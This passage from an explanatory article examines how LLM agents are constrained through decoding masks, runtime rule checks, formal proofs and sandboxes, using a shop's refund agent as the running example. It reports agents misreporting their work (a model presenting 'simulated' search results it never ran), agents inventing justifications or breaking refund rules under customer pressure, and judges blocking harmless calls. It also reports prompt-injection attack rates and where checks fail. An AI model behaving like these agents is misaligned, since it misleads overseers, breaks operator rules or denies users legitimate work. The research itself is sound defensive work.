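The agent could also pay $70 twice. The rule also has an exception for manager-approved refunds. The parser can't check for approval because that information is in the shop's records, not in the text of the call, so the harness would have to look it up and load a different format for that order.

### How masking changes the odds

A mask checks that a valid ending exists, but not how likely the model is to reach one. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect with a small example. A model writes five digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. A string is valid if it starts with 1 or consists entirely of zeros.

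Without a mask, each of the 32 possible strings has a probability of 1/32. Seventeen strings are valid: the 16 that start with 1, and 00000. If we exclude the invalid strings and keep the model's relative probabilities for the rest, 00000 should have a probability of (1/32) / (17/32), or 1/17.

The mask allows both digits in the first position, because each begins at least one valid string. The model therefore starts with 0 half the time. After an initial 0, the mask allows only 0, and renormalization raises its probability from 1/2 to 1 at each of the four remaining positions. The probability of 00000 is 1/2 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1, or 1/2. Each of the other 16 valid strings has probability 1/32.

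Masking makes 00000 more than eight times as likely as it should be. Without masking, a model that started with 0 would complete a valid string only once in 16 attempts, and renormalization discards that information.

The exact correction puts it back. Let h(c) be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the text c, produces a valid output. A theorem in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the correct probability of the next token v:

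```
p(v | c, valid) = p(v | c) × h(c followed by v) / h(c)
```

In the example, h is 17/32 at the start, 1/16 after a 0 and 1 after a 1. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32), which is 1/17 as required. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking gives the right probabilities at a step only if h is the same for every allowed token.

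Computing h requires adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. This is usually infeasible, for the same reason that calculating the exact probability of an action is. Nie and colleagues show that the problem is #P-hard for general grammars, even when the model ignores context. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast solution.

Small formats are an exception, because a program can list every valid string. Nie and colleagues did this for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid strings, using Qwen3-8B. They measured the distortion by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68, compared with 0.44 in the five-digit example. The exact correction reduced it to almost zero.

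### Approximate corrections

A developer can generate outputs with no mask and discard the invalid ones, which gives the right distribution without computing h. In the five-digit example, this takes about two attempts on average. But in one test by Nie and colleagues, which required balanced brackets, the model had about a one in ten million chance of producing a valid output.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small program to estimate h. They label 1,000 unmasked outputs as valid or invalid, then fit the program to predict validity from the parser's current state and the candidate token. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by this estimate. They tested the method with Mistral-7B on 14 grammars for logical expressions and measured the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the correct distribution, where 0 is a perfect match.

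| Method | Average divergence | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| Online sampling | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| Learned correction (logistic regression) | 0.038 | 2.52 |
| Learned correction (small neural network) | 0.035 | 3.64 |

Online sampling records which choices led to dead ends in earlier attempts and makes them less likely in later ones. It did badly partly because it needed so much computation that the researchers had to stop it after 100 samples per grammar. The logistic regression was even faster than plain masking, probably because it avoided choices that force a long ending. The results were less clear for database queries, where plain masking still came closest to the correct distribution on one of four.

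A better distribution may produce only slightly more correct calls. Dang and colleagues approximate the language model with a much simpler statistical model, for which h is easy to compute, and develop several partial outputs in parallel, dropping the less promising ones. With 16 partial outputs, this raised the share of correct function calls from 69.7 to 71.5 per cent, but generation took about three times as long as without constraints. *GrammarRL* (2026) keeps the mask unchanged and trains the model with it switched on, rewarding good complete outputs.

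### Taking an option away from the refund agent

Suppose the shop's model gives a refund a probability of 0.90, a look-up 0.08 and declining to act 0.02. If the harness masks the refund, renormalization divides the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.10, so the look-up gets 0.80 and declining gets 0.20. If the format doesn't allow declining, the look-up gets a probability of 1.

With the refund masked, the agent usually looks up the order, which it would otherwise have done once in 12 or 13 cases, although the lookup is no more useful than before. If the agent has already looked up the order, it will get the same record again and may well face the same choice at the next step. The shop would do better to mask the refund only where the format also allows a sensible alternative, such as emailing a manager.

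The distortion from the five-digit example also appears here, because the model writes its reasoning before the mask applies. In the earlier refund example, the model left the approval rule out of its reasoning in 10 per cent of runs. Of those runs, 60 per cent led to an unapproved refund, compared with 1 per cent of the others. If the harness masks unapproved refunds when the call begins, 10 per cent of calls still follow reasoning that left out the rule. If it instead discards every run that reaches an unapproved refund and starts again, that share falls to about 4 per cent (0.04 / 0.931), because runs with faulty reasoning are discarded more often.

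### Whether the model can still decline

Even when the format allows the model to decline, a mask can make it decline less often. Lee (2026) tested this in *Repair, Not Improvement* with 200 questions from MetaTool, a benchmark on choosing tools. Each question came in two versions, one with a suitable tool among ten candidates and one where none of the ten was suitable and the right answer was "None".

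Three small Qwen3 models answered questions in English and Korean under three conditions, with each question's prompt kept the same across conditions. In the first condition, the models could write freely for up to 256 tokens. In the second, the software stopped them at the end of the first line. In the third, it also applied a mask that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

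| Model and language | No suitable tool: free | No suitable tool: one line | No suitable tool: one line and mask | Suitable tool: free | Suitable tool: one line and mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0 | 59.0 | 35.5 | 26.0 | 43.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0 | 44.0 | 63.5 | 18.5 | 38.5 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0 | 74.5 | 50.5 | 33.8 | 45.0 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0 | 61.5 | 48.5 | 30.9 | 41.0 |
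| 4B, English | 57.0 | 57.0 | 48.2 | 12.9 | 72.5 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2 | 57.7 | 59.7 | 6.0 | 68.7 |

With masking, the models chose the right tool more often than with free writing in all six rows. But they were clearly worse at declining to call a tool in four rows, by up to 29.5 percentage points, and barely changed in the other two. Accuracy over both kinds of question rose by an average of 7.7 points, which hides the models' greater tendency to call a tool. An unnecessary call costs the shop almost nothing if it is a look-up, but the price of the goods if it is a refund.

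The third condition separates the effect of the mask from that of the early stop. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping at the first line lowered the score by 20 points and the mask then raised it by 19.5, so comparing only the first and last conditions would show almost no change. The mask helped mostly by fixing the format. Across all the models, it turned 698 wrong answers into correct refusals to call a tool, and 545 of those had previously contained no readable answer.

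A model can decline in many different words, and the mask may cause some of the losses by blocking some of them. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.60 to "There", as the start of "There is no suitable tool", 0.15 to "None" and 0.25 to a tool's name. Without the mask, it declines 75 per cent of the time. The mask removes "There", which raises the probability of the tool's name to 0.25 / 0.40, or 62.5 per cent. An exploratory analysis by Lee is consistent with this explanation. The probability that the mask removed at the first token predicted the damage only when that probability was above about 0.48.

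These models are very small, and they received the questions as raw text to continue, not in the chat format their developer trained them to use. The two larger models declined more accurately in chat format. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a mask would affect a leading commercial model.

### When a required reply format blocks tool calls

Developers often want an agent's final answer in a fixed JSON format so that another program can read it. Li, Zhang and Lv (*Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, 2026) noticed that an agent in commercial use stopped calling tools when they required such a format. They then tested six open-weight models of 20 to 397 billion parameters, using the same prompt and tools with and without a required format. Every model called a tool in every run without the required format, and none called a tool in any run with it.

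They traced the cause in the server program SGLang. A reply that must be a JSON object has to begin with a brace, but Qwen models open a tool call with a tag that begins with `<`. The mask for the reply forbids `<` at the start, so the model cannot begin a call, however high that character's logit. Setting the tool choice to "required" did not help. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples did not help either, because it only changes the logits, which the mask then overrides.

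It was hard to tell from the replies that anything had gone wrong. One model filled in a company's background with the words "Simulated Web Search Results" without having searched. Others produced a field stating that a search was necessary and then did not search. If the shop required a JSON summary with a refund status field, its agent might report a refund it had been unable to make.

Li and colleagues solved the problem by splitting the work into two steps. The agent first calls tools with no required format, and then a second request, with tools switched off, turns the results into JSON. In their tests, this restored tool calls in every run and kept every reply valid, but it required an extra model call.

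The main comparison ran a single prompt, about an order for LED strip lights, five times per condition. More than 200 other queries to one of the Qwen models also produced no tool calls. The explanation is well supported for Qwen's tag in SGLang but less so for the other models, whose calls the researchers did not trace. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini kept calling tools when the format was required, and the reason is unknown because outsiders can't see how OpenAI enforces the format. A mask that allowed either a tool call or a JSON reply would avoid the conflict, so the fault is in how the software combined the two features.

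### Rules inside a diffusion model

Once a left-to-right model has moved on to a tool call's arguments, a mask can't change the tool's name. Diffusion language models leave more room for correction. CoDA, a system by Cardei and colleagues, uses this to enforce rules about tools and arguments while the model is still refining a call.

At each step, CoDA forms a draft from the most likely token at every position. A parser finds the tool names and sensitive arguments in the draft, and CoDA suppresses tokens that would lead to a forbidden value. CoDA checks whole values instead of single tokens. For example, suppose the only permitted recipients are Alice and Bob, and their names are split into the tokens `Al`, `ice`, `B` and `ob`. Checking each token separately would also allow "Alob". When a correction changes the tool's name, CoDA resets the old tool's arguments, and the model writes them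 again.

Diffusion models can also avoid the distortion that masking causes, at least within a single step. In each step, the model predicts a distribution for each position independently of what it picks elsewhere, so a program can group together all the texts that leave a finite automaton in the same state. This is impossible with a left-to-right model. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that such an algorithm samples exactly from the constrained distribution. The sampling is exact only relative to the separate predictions, which ignore how well the words at different positions go together.

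Cardei and colleagues tested CoDA on AgentDojo, where text that the agent reads while working contains an attacker's instructions. The attacker could revise the text up to 100 times for each case. The table gives the results for the model DiffusionGemma.

| Tasks | Successful attacks: no rules | Successful attacks: hand-made rules | Successful attacks: rules written by a model | Tasks completed: no rules | Tasks completed: hand-made rules |
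|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack messages | 95% | 0% | 0% | 63% | 67% |
| Office work | 29% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 52% |
| Travel | 74% | 0% | 0% | 25% | 69% |
| Banking | 78% | 0% | 9–12.5% | 54% | 44% |

The rules are fixed before the agent reads any outside text, so an attacker can't persuade the agent to break them and can at most steer it among permitted actions. The protection therefore depends on the quality of the rules. People had revised the hand-made rules over several rounds, partly in response to test results, and the researchers treat them as an upper bound. When leading commercial models wrote the rules from the user's request alone, about a tenth of the attacks on banking tasks succeeded.

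The agent did much worse when the hand-made rules were applied only at the last step, completing 35 per cent of the Slack tasks and none of the banking tasks, presumably because the rest of the text could not adapt to the correction. Enforcing the rules throughout increased the time for an office task from six seconds to 19, though Slack tasks took about as long as before. The study did not include a left-to-right model with an equivalent mask, so it doesn't establish that diffusion models are easier to constrain.

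CoDA can enforce a rule only if a program can recognise a violation in the text of the call. In the banking tests, it protected the arguments for recipients and new passwords, but not amounts. Such rules would have stopped a payment to a stranger, but not a refund of $1,400 to a customer who was owed $140.

### Who can use these methods

All these methods change probabilities before the software draws a token, so they require control over decoding. Someone who runs an open-weight model has that control, and the server programs SGLang and vLLM both include XGrammar. CoDA also requires a diffusion model whose intermediate steps are accessible.

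According to Dang and colleagues, commercial services such as OpenAI's already use masking, so a business that rents a model can send a schema and let the provider apply the mask. But if the service doesn't reveal token probabilities, the business can't apply its own correction or find out whether the mask removed 1 per cent of the probability at some step or 90 per cent.

Discarding unwanted outputs and trying again works with any model, because it needs only the finished text. If the model proposes a forbidden refund 90 per cent of the time, the harness needs ten attempts on average to get something else. The harness also has to recognise the forbidden call before running it.

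## Checking tool calls and their effects

A runtime check is a program outside the model that recognises forbidden calls before the harness runs them. It examines each proposed call, its arguments and the history of the run, then allows, blocks or repairs the call.

### The refund rule as a program

Formally, the shop's rule requires the following at every step t of a run:

```
if    a_t = issue_refund(x, m)  and  m > 100
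then  approved(x) is in the shop's records before step t
```

Here x is an order number, m is an amount in dollars, and approved(x) is an entry that appears when a manager approves a refund on order x. The check blocks any call that would make this statement false. The table follows the espresso complaint, starting with the same unlucky draw as before.

| Step | Proposed call | Approval on record for 4417 | Decision |
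|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `look_up_order`, order 4417 | no | allow |
| 2 | `issue_refund`, order 4417, $140 | no | block |
| 3 | `send_email` to the manager | no | allow |
| 4 | `issue_refund`, order 4417, $140 | yes | allow |
| 5 | `send_email` to the customer | yes | allow |
| 6 | `done` | yes | allow |

At step 2, the harness returns a message that order 4417 has no approval, and the message becomes context for the model's next attempt. After step 3, the manager approves the refund in the shop's staff system. The call at step 4 is identical to the one at step 2, but the history now includes the manager's approval.

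The check blocks every unapproved refund as long as the records are correct, the agent can't write to them, and every refund passes through the check. The model can still propose unapproved refunds, as it can with the if-statement in the refund tool's code.

### Calls that leave no permitted way to finish

Company manuals also contain duties that an agent must fulfil before it finishes. A call that breaks no rule itself can still make a later violation unavoidable. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a check for such calls. Language models translate a company's manual into formal rules once, and the check applies them in every run.

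Rules about order are in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means that something holds at every step, F that it happens at some point before the run ends, and O that it has happened by now. Two rules for the shop might be

```
G ( large_refund(x) → O approved(x) )
F customer_told(x)
```

The top line is the refund rule, and the bottom line requires telling the customer the outcome before closing the case. MENTOR tracks each x separately, so an approval for order 4417 doesn't permit a large refund on order 4418.

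A solver handles the rules about arguments. It is a program that works out whether a set of conditions on numbers and text can all be true at once. In the paper's main example, a travel manual allows business class only if the traveller has an urgent reason and no economy seat is left. The solver can detect a forbidden booking and find a permitted alternative, such as the same flight in economy. Without a check, agents often invented an urgent reason. MENTOR accepts a reason only if the user's request contains one.

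MENTOR finds calls that lead to a dead end by turning the rules about order into a game on a finite graph. The agent picks a call, and the environment picks its result, such as an approval or a refusal. Each position stores the requirements the run still has to meet. A call that breaks a rule leads to a losing position, and `done` leads to the winning one only if no duty is still open. An algorithm then marks the calls that lose at once or make losing unavoidable. It also marks the calls that make progress on an open duty.

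Suppose the shop requires an email to the warehouse about every broken item but forbids emails to the warehouse about orders it has already refunded. If the agent refunds the broken espresso machine first, it hasn't yet broken either rule, but it must then either send a forbidden email or skip a required one. A check that only detects broken rules would allow the refund, but MENTOR would block it until the agent had emailed the warehouse.

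When MENTOR blocks a call, it returns the relevant sentence of the manual and suggests a call that would be allowed, either a missing earlier step or the same call with different arguments. After a permitted call, it reminds the agent of any open duties. With open-weight models, it can also mask forbidden tokens and raise the probability of helpful ones.

A blocked agent can get stuck if it gets no advice on what to do instead. In one run, DynaGuard, which uses a language model as its judge, blocked 50 calls in a row, including harmless look-ups, because the judge misread the manual. AgentSpec, which applies fixed rules without suggesting alternatives, blocked a request for business class in 13 of 20 runs of one task, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight.

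Advice can also be wrong for the task. A solver that looked for a permitted amount could suggest refunding $100, when the useful advice is to email the manager, which is the missing step.

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR on 191 tasks in four domains. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which all five attempts succeeded.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | GPT-5.4 mini with MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone | Claude Haiku 4.5 with MENTOR |
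|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62 | 77 | 64 | 72 |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49 | 63 | 58 | 72 |
| Retail | 21 | 40 | 23 | 26 |
| Airline | 34 | 61 | 55 | 64 |

MENTOR did better in all eight comparisons, although standard errors of five to eight points make the smaller gains uncertain. On a separate benchmark of banking and healthcare procedures, the weakest models improved the most. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0 to 76 per cent on the banking tasks, while the much stronger Qwen3.6-27B rose from 82 to 90 per cent.

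In five of the eight comparisons in the table, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds fell by two to nine points. MENTOR therefore seems to make agents more consistent without helping them solve many new tasks. A mistake in the formal rules could contribute to this pattern, because it would block the right solution in every attempt.

### A check with a proof

A check is itself a program and can contain bugs. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, reduce this risk by writing both the rules and the check in Lean, a language in which a programmer can also write proofs that the computer verifies. The decision depends on four conditions:

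```
allow the call  ⇔  at least one permit covers it
                   and every requirement that applies holds
                   and no prohibition applies
                   and no part of the evaluation failed
```

LEANGUARD blocks any call without a permit by default, which matters when data is missing. Suppose a rule allows a refund if the order is "not already refunded", and the database doesn't respond. A carelessly written program might find no record of a refund and allow the refund, but LEANGUARD blocks it.

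The central theorem states that every call LEANGUARD allows satisfies the formal rules, under an independent mathematical definition of what those rules mean. Lean checks the proof once, when the developer builds the rule set, so individual calls don't need new proofs.

The researchers tested five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench. Each model attempted every task once without the check, once with bare refusals, and once with refusals that named the broken rule and gave a hint.

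| Measure | No check | Bare refusal | Refusal with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls that took effect | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs that a model judged to break the written rules | 9.7% | 5.6% | 6.5% |
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The researchers counted the 33 calls by replaying the unchecked runs through the formal rules. They could not tell from the recordings whether the customer had confirmed a change, so the true number is probably higher. In the two sets of checked runs, LEANGUARD stopped 338 changes that lacked the customer's confirmation.

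Sankar and colleagues point out that the zeros are guaranteed, because LEANGUARD runs only calls that satisfy the rules used for counting. The second row is a more independent test, because the judge compared each run with the full written rules. Apparent violations fell by between a third and two fifths. An audit of the runs flagged under the version with reasons found three causes: the judge had ignored facts available to LEANGUARD, the written rules included requirements missing from the formal ones, or the record of a customer's confirmation was wrong.

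The drop in completed tasks was statistically significant for bare refusals but not for refusals with reasons, though this does not show that giving reasons prevented the drop. With reasons, success still fell by 7.9 points in retail tasks, while it rose slightly in airline and telecom tasks. Reasons did help agents recover. Agents given a reason met the missing requirement and then carried out the action in 9.1 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent after a bare refusal.

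LEANGUARD can also search for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable, and prove that the rules allow the result. The search requires the change to preserve what the user wanted. On recorded refusals, it found a repair for 88 of the 252 calls with unsuitable arguments, typically in two milliseconds. In 64 of the 88, the repair was to send the refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these repairs, so their effect on task success is unknown.

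### How blocking affects the task

In other tests, checked agents completed more tasks. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents AGENT-C, which has a small language for rules such as "before reading an order, authenticate the customer". Before each call, a solver checks whether the history, with that call added, can still continue in a way that satisfies every rule. If it can't, AGENT-C has the model generate another call. With open-weight models, it can go back to the start of the call, but with commercial models it has to request a new reply.

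One rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its system prompt, but when a customer insisted, it still tried to send the money to a PayPal account. With AGENT-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

The table gives results on τ-bench's ordinary tasks. With AGENT-C, every run obeyed the formal rules.

| Model and domain | Runs that obeyed the rules without AGENT-C | Tasks completed within the rules without AGENT-C | Tasks completed within the rules with AGENT-C |
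|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

These results look better than LEANGUARD's partly because the two studies measured success differently. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also obeyed the rules. An unchecked agent that finishes a task by breaking a rule scores nothing, so AGENT-C gains a point whenever it gets the agent to finish such a task within the rules. The LEANGUARD study scored task completion separately from compliance, so preventing a forbidden shortcut could only lower the completion score. AGENT-C also raised Qwen3-32B's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

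*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) tested how the response to a violation affects the rest of the run. Seven models had to follow set procedures using artificial arithmetic tools, and a score between 0 and 1 measured how much of each procedure they obeyed. In one setting, the harness stopped a violating call and warned the model, but did not keep blocking the call if the model persisted. In another, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

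Warnings raised the score for five of the seven models, for example from 0.79 to 0.96 for Gemma-4-31B, but slightly lowered it for the other two, which already scored well. Ending the run gave three models a lower score than either warnings or no intervention. Kimi-K2.6 fell from 0.83 without intervention to 0.72, because a run that ends early leaves the remaining steps undone.

A check can guarantee that an agent never makes a forbidden payment, but not that it does everything it should. If a rule says the agent must eventually tell the customer the outcome, the agent might still do so at the next step, so no check can declare the rule broken until the run ends. AgentLTL leaves such rules for a later review. MENTOR instead blocks `done` while a duty is unfulfilled, but in the four-domain tests it stopped blocking after 25 calls so that a stuck agent could finish.

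Elkoussy and Perez warn that stopping a procedure halfway can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the shop's harness ended a run just after the agent issued a refund, the case would still be open, and an employee might refund the order again. The shop therefore needs a way to handle unfinished cases, such as handing them to a person with a list of the completed steps.

### What the proof covers

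A shop that buys a proven check might expect more than the proof provides:

```
proved:   every call that runs satisfies the formal rules, given the recorded facts
wanted:   every call that runs satisfies the manual, given the true facts
```

Closing this gap requires a correct translation of the manual and correct records. As Sankar and colleagues state, the guarantee also assumes that every call that matters passes through the check.

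Even a short rule is difficult to translate into a formal one. "A manager must approve any refund above $100" does not specify whether an approval covers an order or an amount, or whether the agent can use it twice. The formal rule given earlier requires only some approval on the order, so once a manager has approved a $140 refund, the rule would also allow one of $1,400. A proof that the program enforces the rule perfectly would not reveal this problem.

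Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, had a language model translate the written rules for two customer-service domains into formal ones, and compared the results with the tools' definitions. They found structural defects in 37 per cent of the candidate airline rules and 13 per cent of the retail ones. For example, the instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate users. Another rule required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read information.

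Defects like these are relatively easy to find because they stop legitimate work. Yu and colleagues also replay recorded runs against new rules, and during development this exposed a rule that refused 95.9 per cent of the calls it covered in successful runs. A rule that is missing or allows too much doesn't block legitimate work, so people have to look for such errors by comparing the formal rules with the manual.

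MENTOR's translation process includes some of this comparison. One model writes the rules, another writes example runs and labels them as compliant or not, and a program reports where the rules and labels disagree. Agreement suggests a good translation but does not prove it, since both models may misread the same sentence. Results also depend on which model writes the rules. In the Operations domain, an agent based on Qwen3-8B succeeded in all three attempts on 64 per cent of tasks with rules written by Claude Opus 5, but on only 34 per cent with rules written by Qwen3.8. For LEANGUARD, a language model drafted the rules, and people reviewed and corrected them. The finished rules for the three τ²-bench domains total 583 lines.

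A check with correct rules can still fail if it is given false facts. When a tool returns ordinary prose, MENTOR uses a language model to turn it into a label that the rules can use. Suppose the manager replies, "Fine, once they've sent the machine back." If the labelling model records this as an approval, the check will allow the payment too early. In the Sneaky Sasquatch domain, replacing GPT-4.1 as the labelling model with open models that had no special training cut the share of tasks that succeeded in all three attempts from about 80 per cent to under 10 per cent. In retail, the change made little difference. A small model trained for labelling did nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini.

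The shop can avoid this error by having the manager press a button instead of writing an email. LEANGUARD's design uses a trusted confirmation screen and ties each single-use confirmation to one action, its arguments and the current state of the records. In the τ²-bench experiments, however, a language model stood in for the screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

### Permitted calls that add up to a forbidden result

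Suppose the agent issues three $90 refunds on order 4417. The original rule allows each one because none is above $100, but together they come to $270, which is more than both the limit and the price of the machine. The agent might do this unintentionally, for example if the harness has shortened its context and it no longer includes an earlier refund, or if the agent treats three messages from the same customer as separate complaints.

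The fault lies in the rule, which limits single calls when the shop wants to limit the total paid on an order. Let R(x) be the amount already refunded on order x, and let A(x) be the total that a manager has approved for it, or zero if there is no approval. The corrected rule allows a refund of m only if

```
R(x) + m  ≤  max(100, A(x))
```

The check allows the first $90 refund, which brings the total to $90, but blocks the second, which would bring it to $180. If a manager approves $140, the agent can pay up to $140 in total, in one or more parts. The same formula prevents the agent from paying the approved amount twice or paying $1,400 instead.

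R(x) has to come from the shop's payment records, because another run may have refunded the same order the day before. Two refunds could also both pass the check if they are in progress at once and neither has reached the records. LEANGUARD deals with this by recording a reservation before a tool runs. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation keeps counting against the limit, so an unanswered payment request can't lead to a second payment.

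A check can enforce a limit on a total only if someone has written that limit down. MENTOR's rules can use the number of earlier calls and the values in them, which is the information such limits require. But the shop must still decide which totals matter, because neither a solver nor a proof can determine that. Some requirements also depend on more than one history, such as non-interference, the requirement that one activity has no influence on another. Elkoussy and Perez note that their logic can't express it.

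### When a call can do anything

The corrected rule works because `issue_refund` always does the same thing, so the check can predict its effect from the order number and the amount. Many agents also have a tool that runs shell commands or code, and its argument can be any program. The effect of a call to that tool depends on the program, so the check would have to work out what the program does.

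No checker can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will delete the shop's order database. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P that leaves the database alone will finish. We could write a new program that runs P and then deletes the database, and run the checker on it. The new program deletes the database only if P finishes, so the checker's result would tell us whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this in every case.

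Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, extends this result to behaviour in general. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. A checker can still decide whether a script contains the word "delete", because that is a property of its text, but finding the word doesn't establish whether the script will delete anything.

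The theorem rules out a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. A conservative checker is still possible. It allows a program only if it can show that the program is safe, so it never allows a forbidden program but blocks some harmless ones. Blocking every script would be safe but useless, and a more useful checker might allow a short list of read-only commands with plain file names as arguments.

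LEANGUARD follows this approach. On DTap, a benchmark of ordinary tasks and attacks in simulated business applications, it stopped 5,792 calls because it could not determine their effects. Of these, 2,728 were general shell commands. Others were more routine actions, such as buying shares at the market price, where the cost is unknown until the trade goes through.

Simpler checks of shell commands establish much less. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a program that checks a command's syntax, whether the software it names exists, and whether that software accepts the given options. On 9,930 commands for 482 tools, it caught 95.8 per cent of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0 per cent of valid ones. A version that gave no verdict on one ambiguous type of option caught just as many invalid commands and wrongly flagged 7.0 per cent of valid ones.

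The first two tests produced no false alarms and caught half of the errors. They caught half because Althoubi's benchmark contains equal numbers of four types of error, and these tests catch every error of two of those types. Four fifths of the benchmark's commands were invalid. If only 50 in every 1,000 of an agent's commands were invalid, the full check would catch about 48 of them but wrongly flag 95 valid ones.

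These tests check only that a command is well formed, so a correctly written command to delete the order database would pass even if the agent had no permission to run it. Althoubi designed the check for agents that make mistakes, and recommends a sandbox for cases where an agent might deliberately work against the check.

The effect of a call can also depend on when it runs. Althoubi tested several ways for an agent to describe a change to a file. After the file shifted by one line, instructions to replace lines by number went wrong without an error message in 99.1 per cent of cases. Instructions that quoted the exact text to replace never went wrong silently, because the software rejected the change if it couldn't find that text. A developer can therefore make a call's effect more predictable by choosing a format that includes what the agent expects to find.

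### Narrower tools and sandboxes

Instead of analysing a powerful tool, the shop can replace it with a weaker one. If the agent uses a shell only to read delivery logs, a tool that takes an order number and returns the log does the same job and can't delete anything. The shop could also remove the amount parameter from `issue_refund` and have the code refund the recorded price. The model then couldn't choose the wrong amount, but it also couldn't give a partial refund, such as $20 for a scratch.

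The same trade-off applies to emails. If the email tool could only send one of 30 approved messages to the address on the order, the agent couldn't make unapproved promises of money, but it also couldn't answer unusual questions. A person could review unusual messages before they go out, but that would take up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Some work, such as programming, needs a general tool, because the agent has to run new code and its developer can't list the permitted programs in advance. The developer can run that code in a sandbox, where the operating system limits what any program can reach, for example by allowing access to one folder and blocking the network. The sandbox applies these limits when a program tries to open a file or make a connection, so it doesn't have to predict what the program will do. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't prevent it from enforcing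 them.

A sandbox protects only what is outside it, and only if its own software works correctly. The incident during OpenAI's internal evaluations showed the harm a gap in the isolation can cause. The agent's work also has to leave the sandbox eventually to be useful. A software team can review a patch before adopting it, but a payment made inside a sandbox with no network reaches nobody. If the sandbox allows a connection to the payment service, the shop still needs to check each payment.

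The LEANGUARD tests on DTap show that tight restrictions can make agents much less useful. The agents had permission to read a customer's records and public data, but not to change anything. Attacks in which the user's own request was malicious succeeded 5.9 per cent of the time, down from 57.9 per cent without the check. The success rate of attacks hidden in data the agent read fell from 22.3 to 3.8 per cent. But the agents completed only 12.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 53.1 per cent.

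Refused permissions caused nearly all of that loss. The agents failed 1,918 ordinary tasks that they had completed without the check. In 992 of them, the check first blocked the agent from registering a medical patient, and in another 810 it first blocked some other change that the agent had no authority or approval to make. Only 67 were first blocked because LEANGUARD could not determine a call's effect. In telecom, few ordinary tasks required changes, and agents completed 75.3 per cent of ordinary tasks with the check and 75.1 per cent without it. The success rate of direct attacks there fell from 55.1 to 2.4 per cent with the check.

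These figures describe an extreme setting, in which the researchers never gave permission for any change. A real shop would let its agent pay small refunds and would have managers approve large ones. The agent would then complete more tasks, but each permission would give it another way to do harm, which the shop would need a rule to cover.
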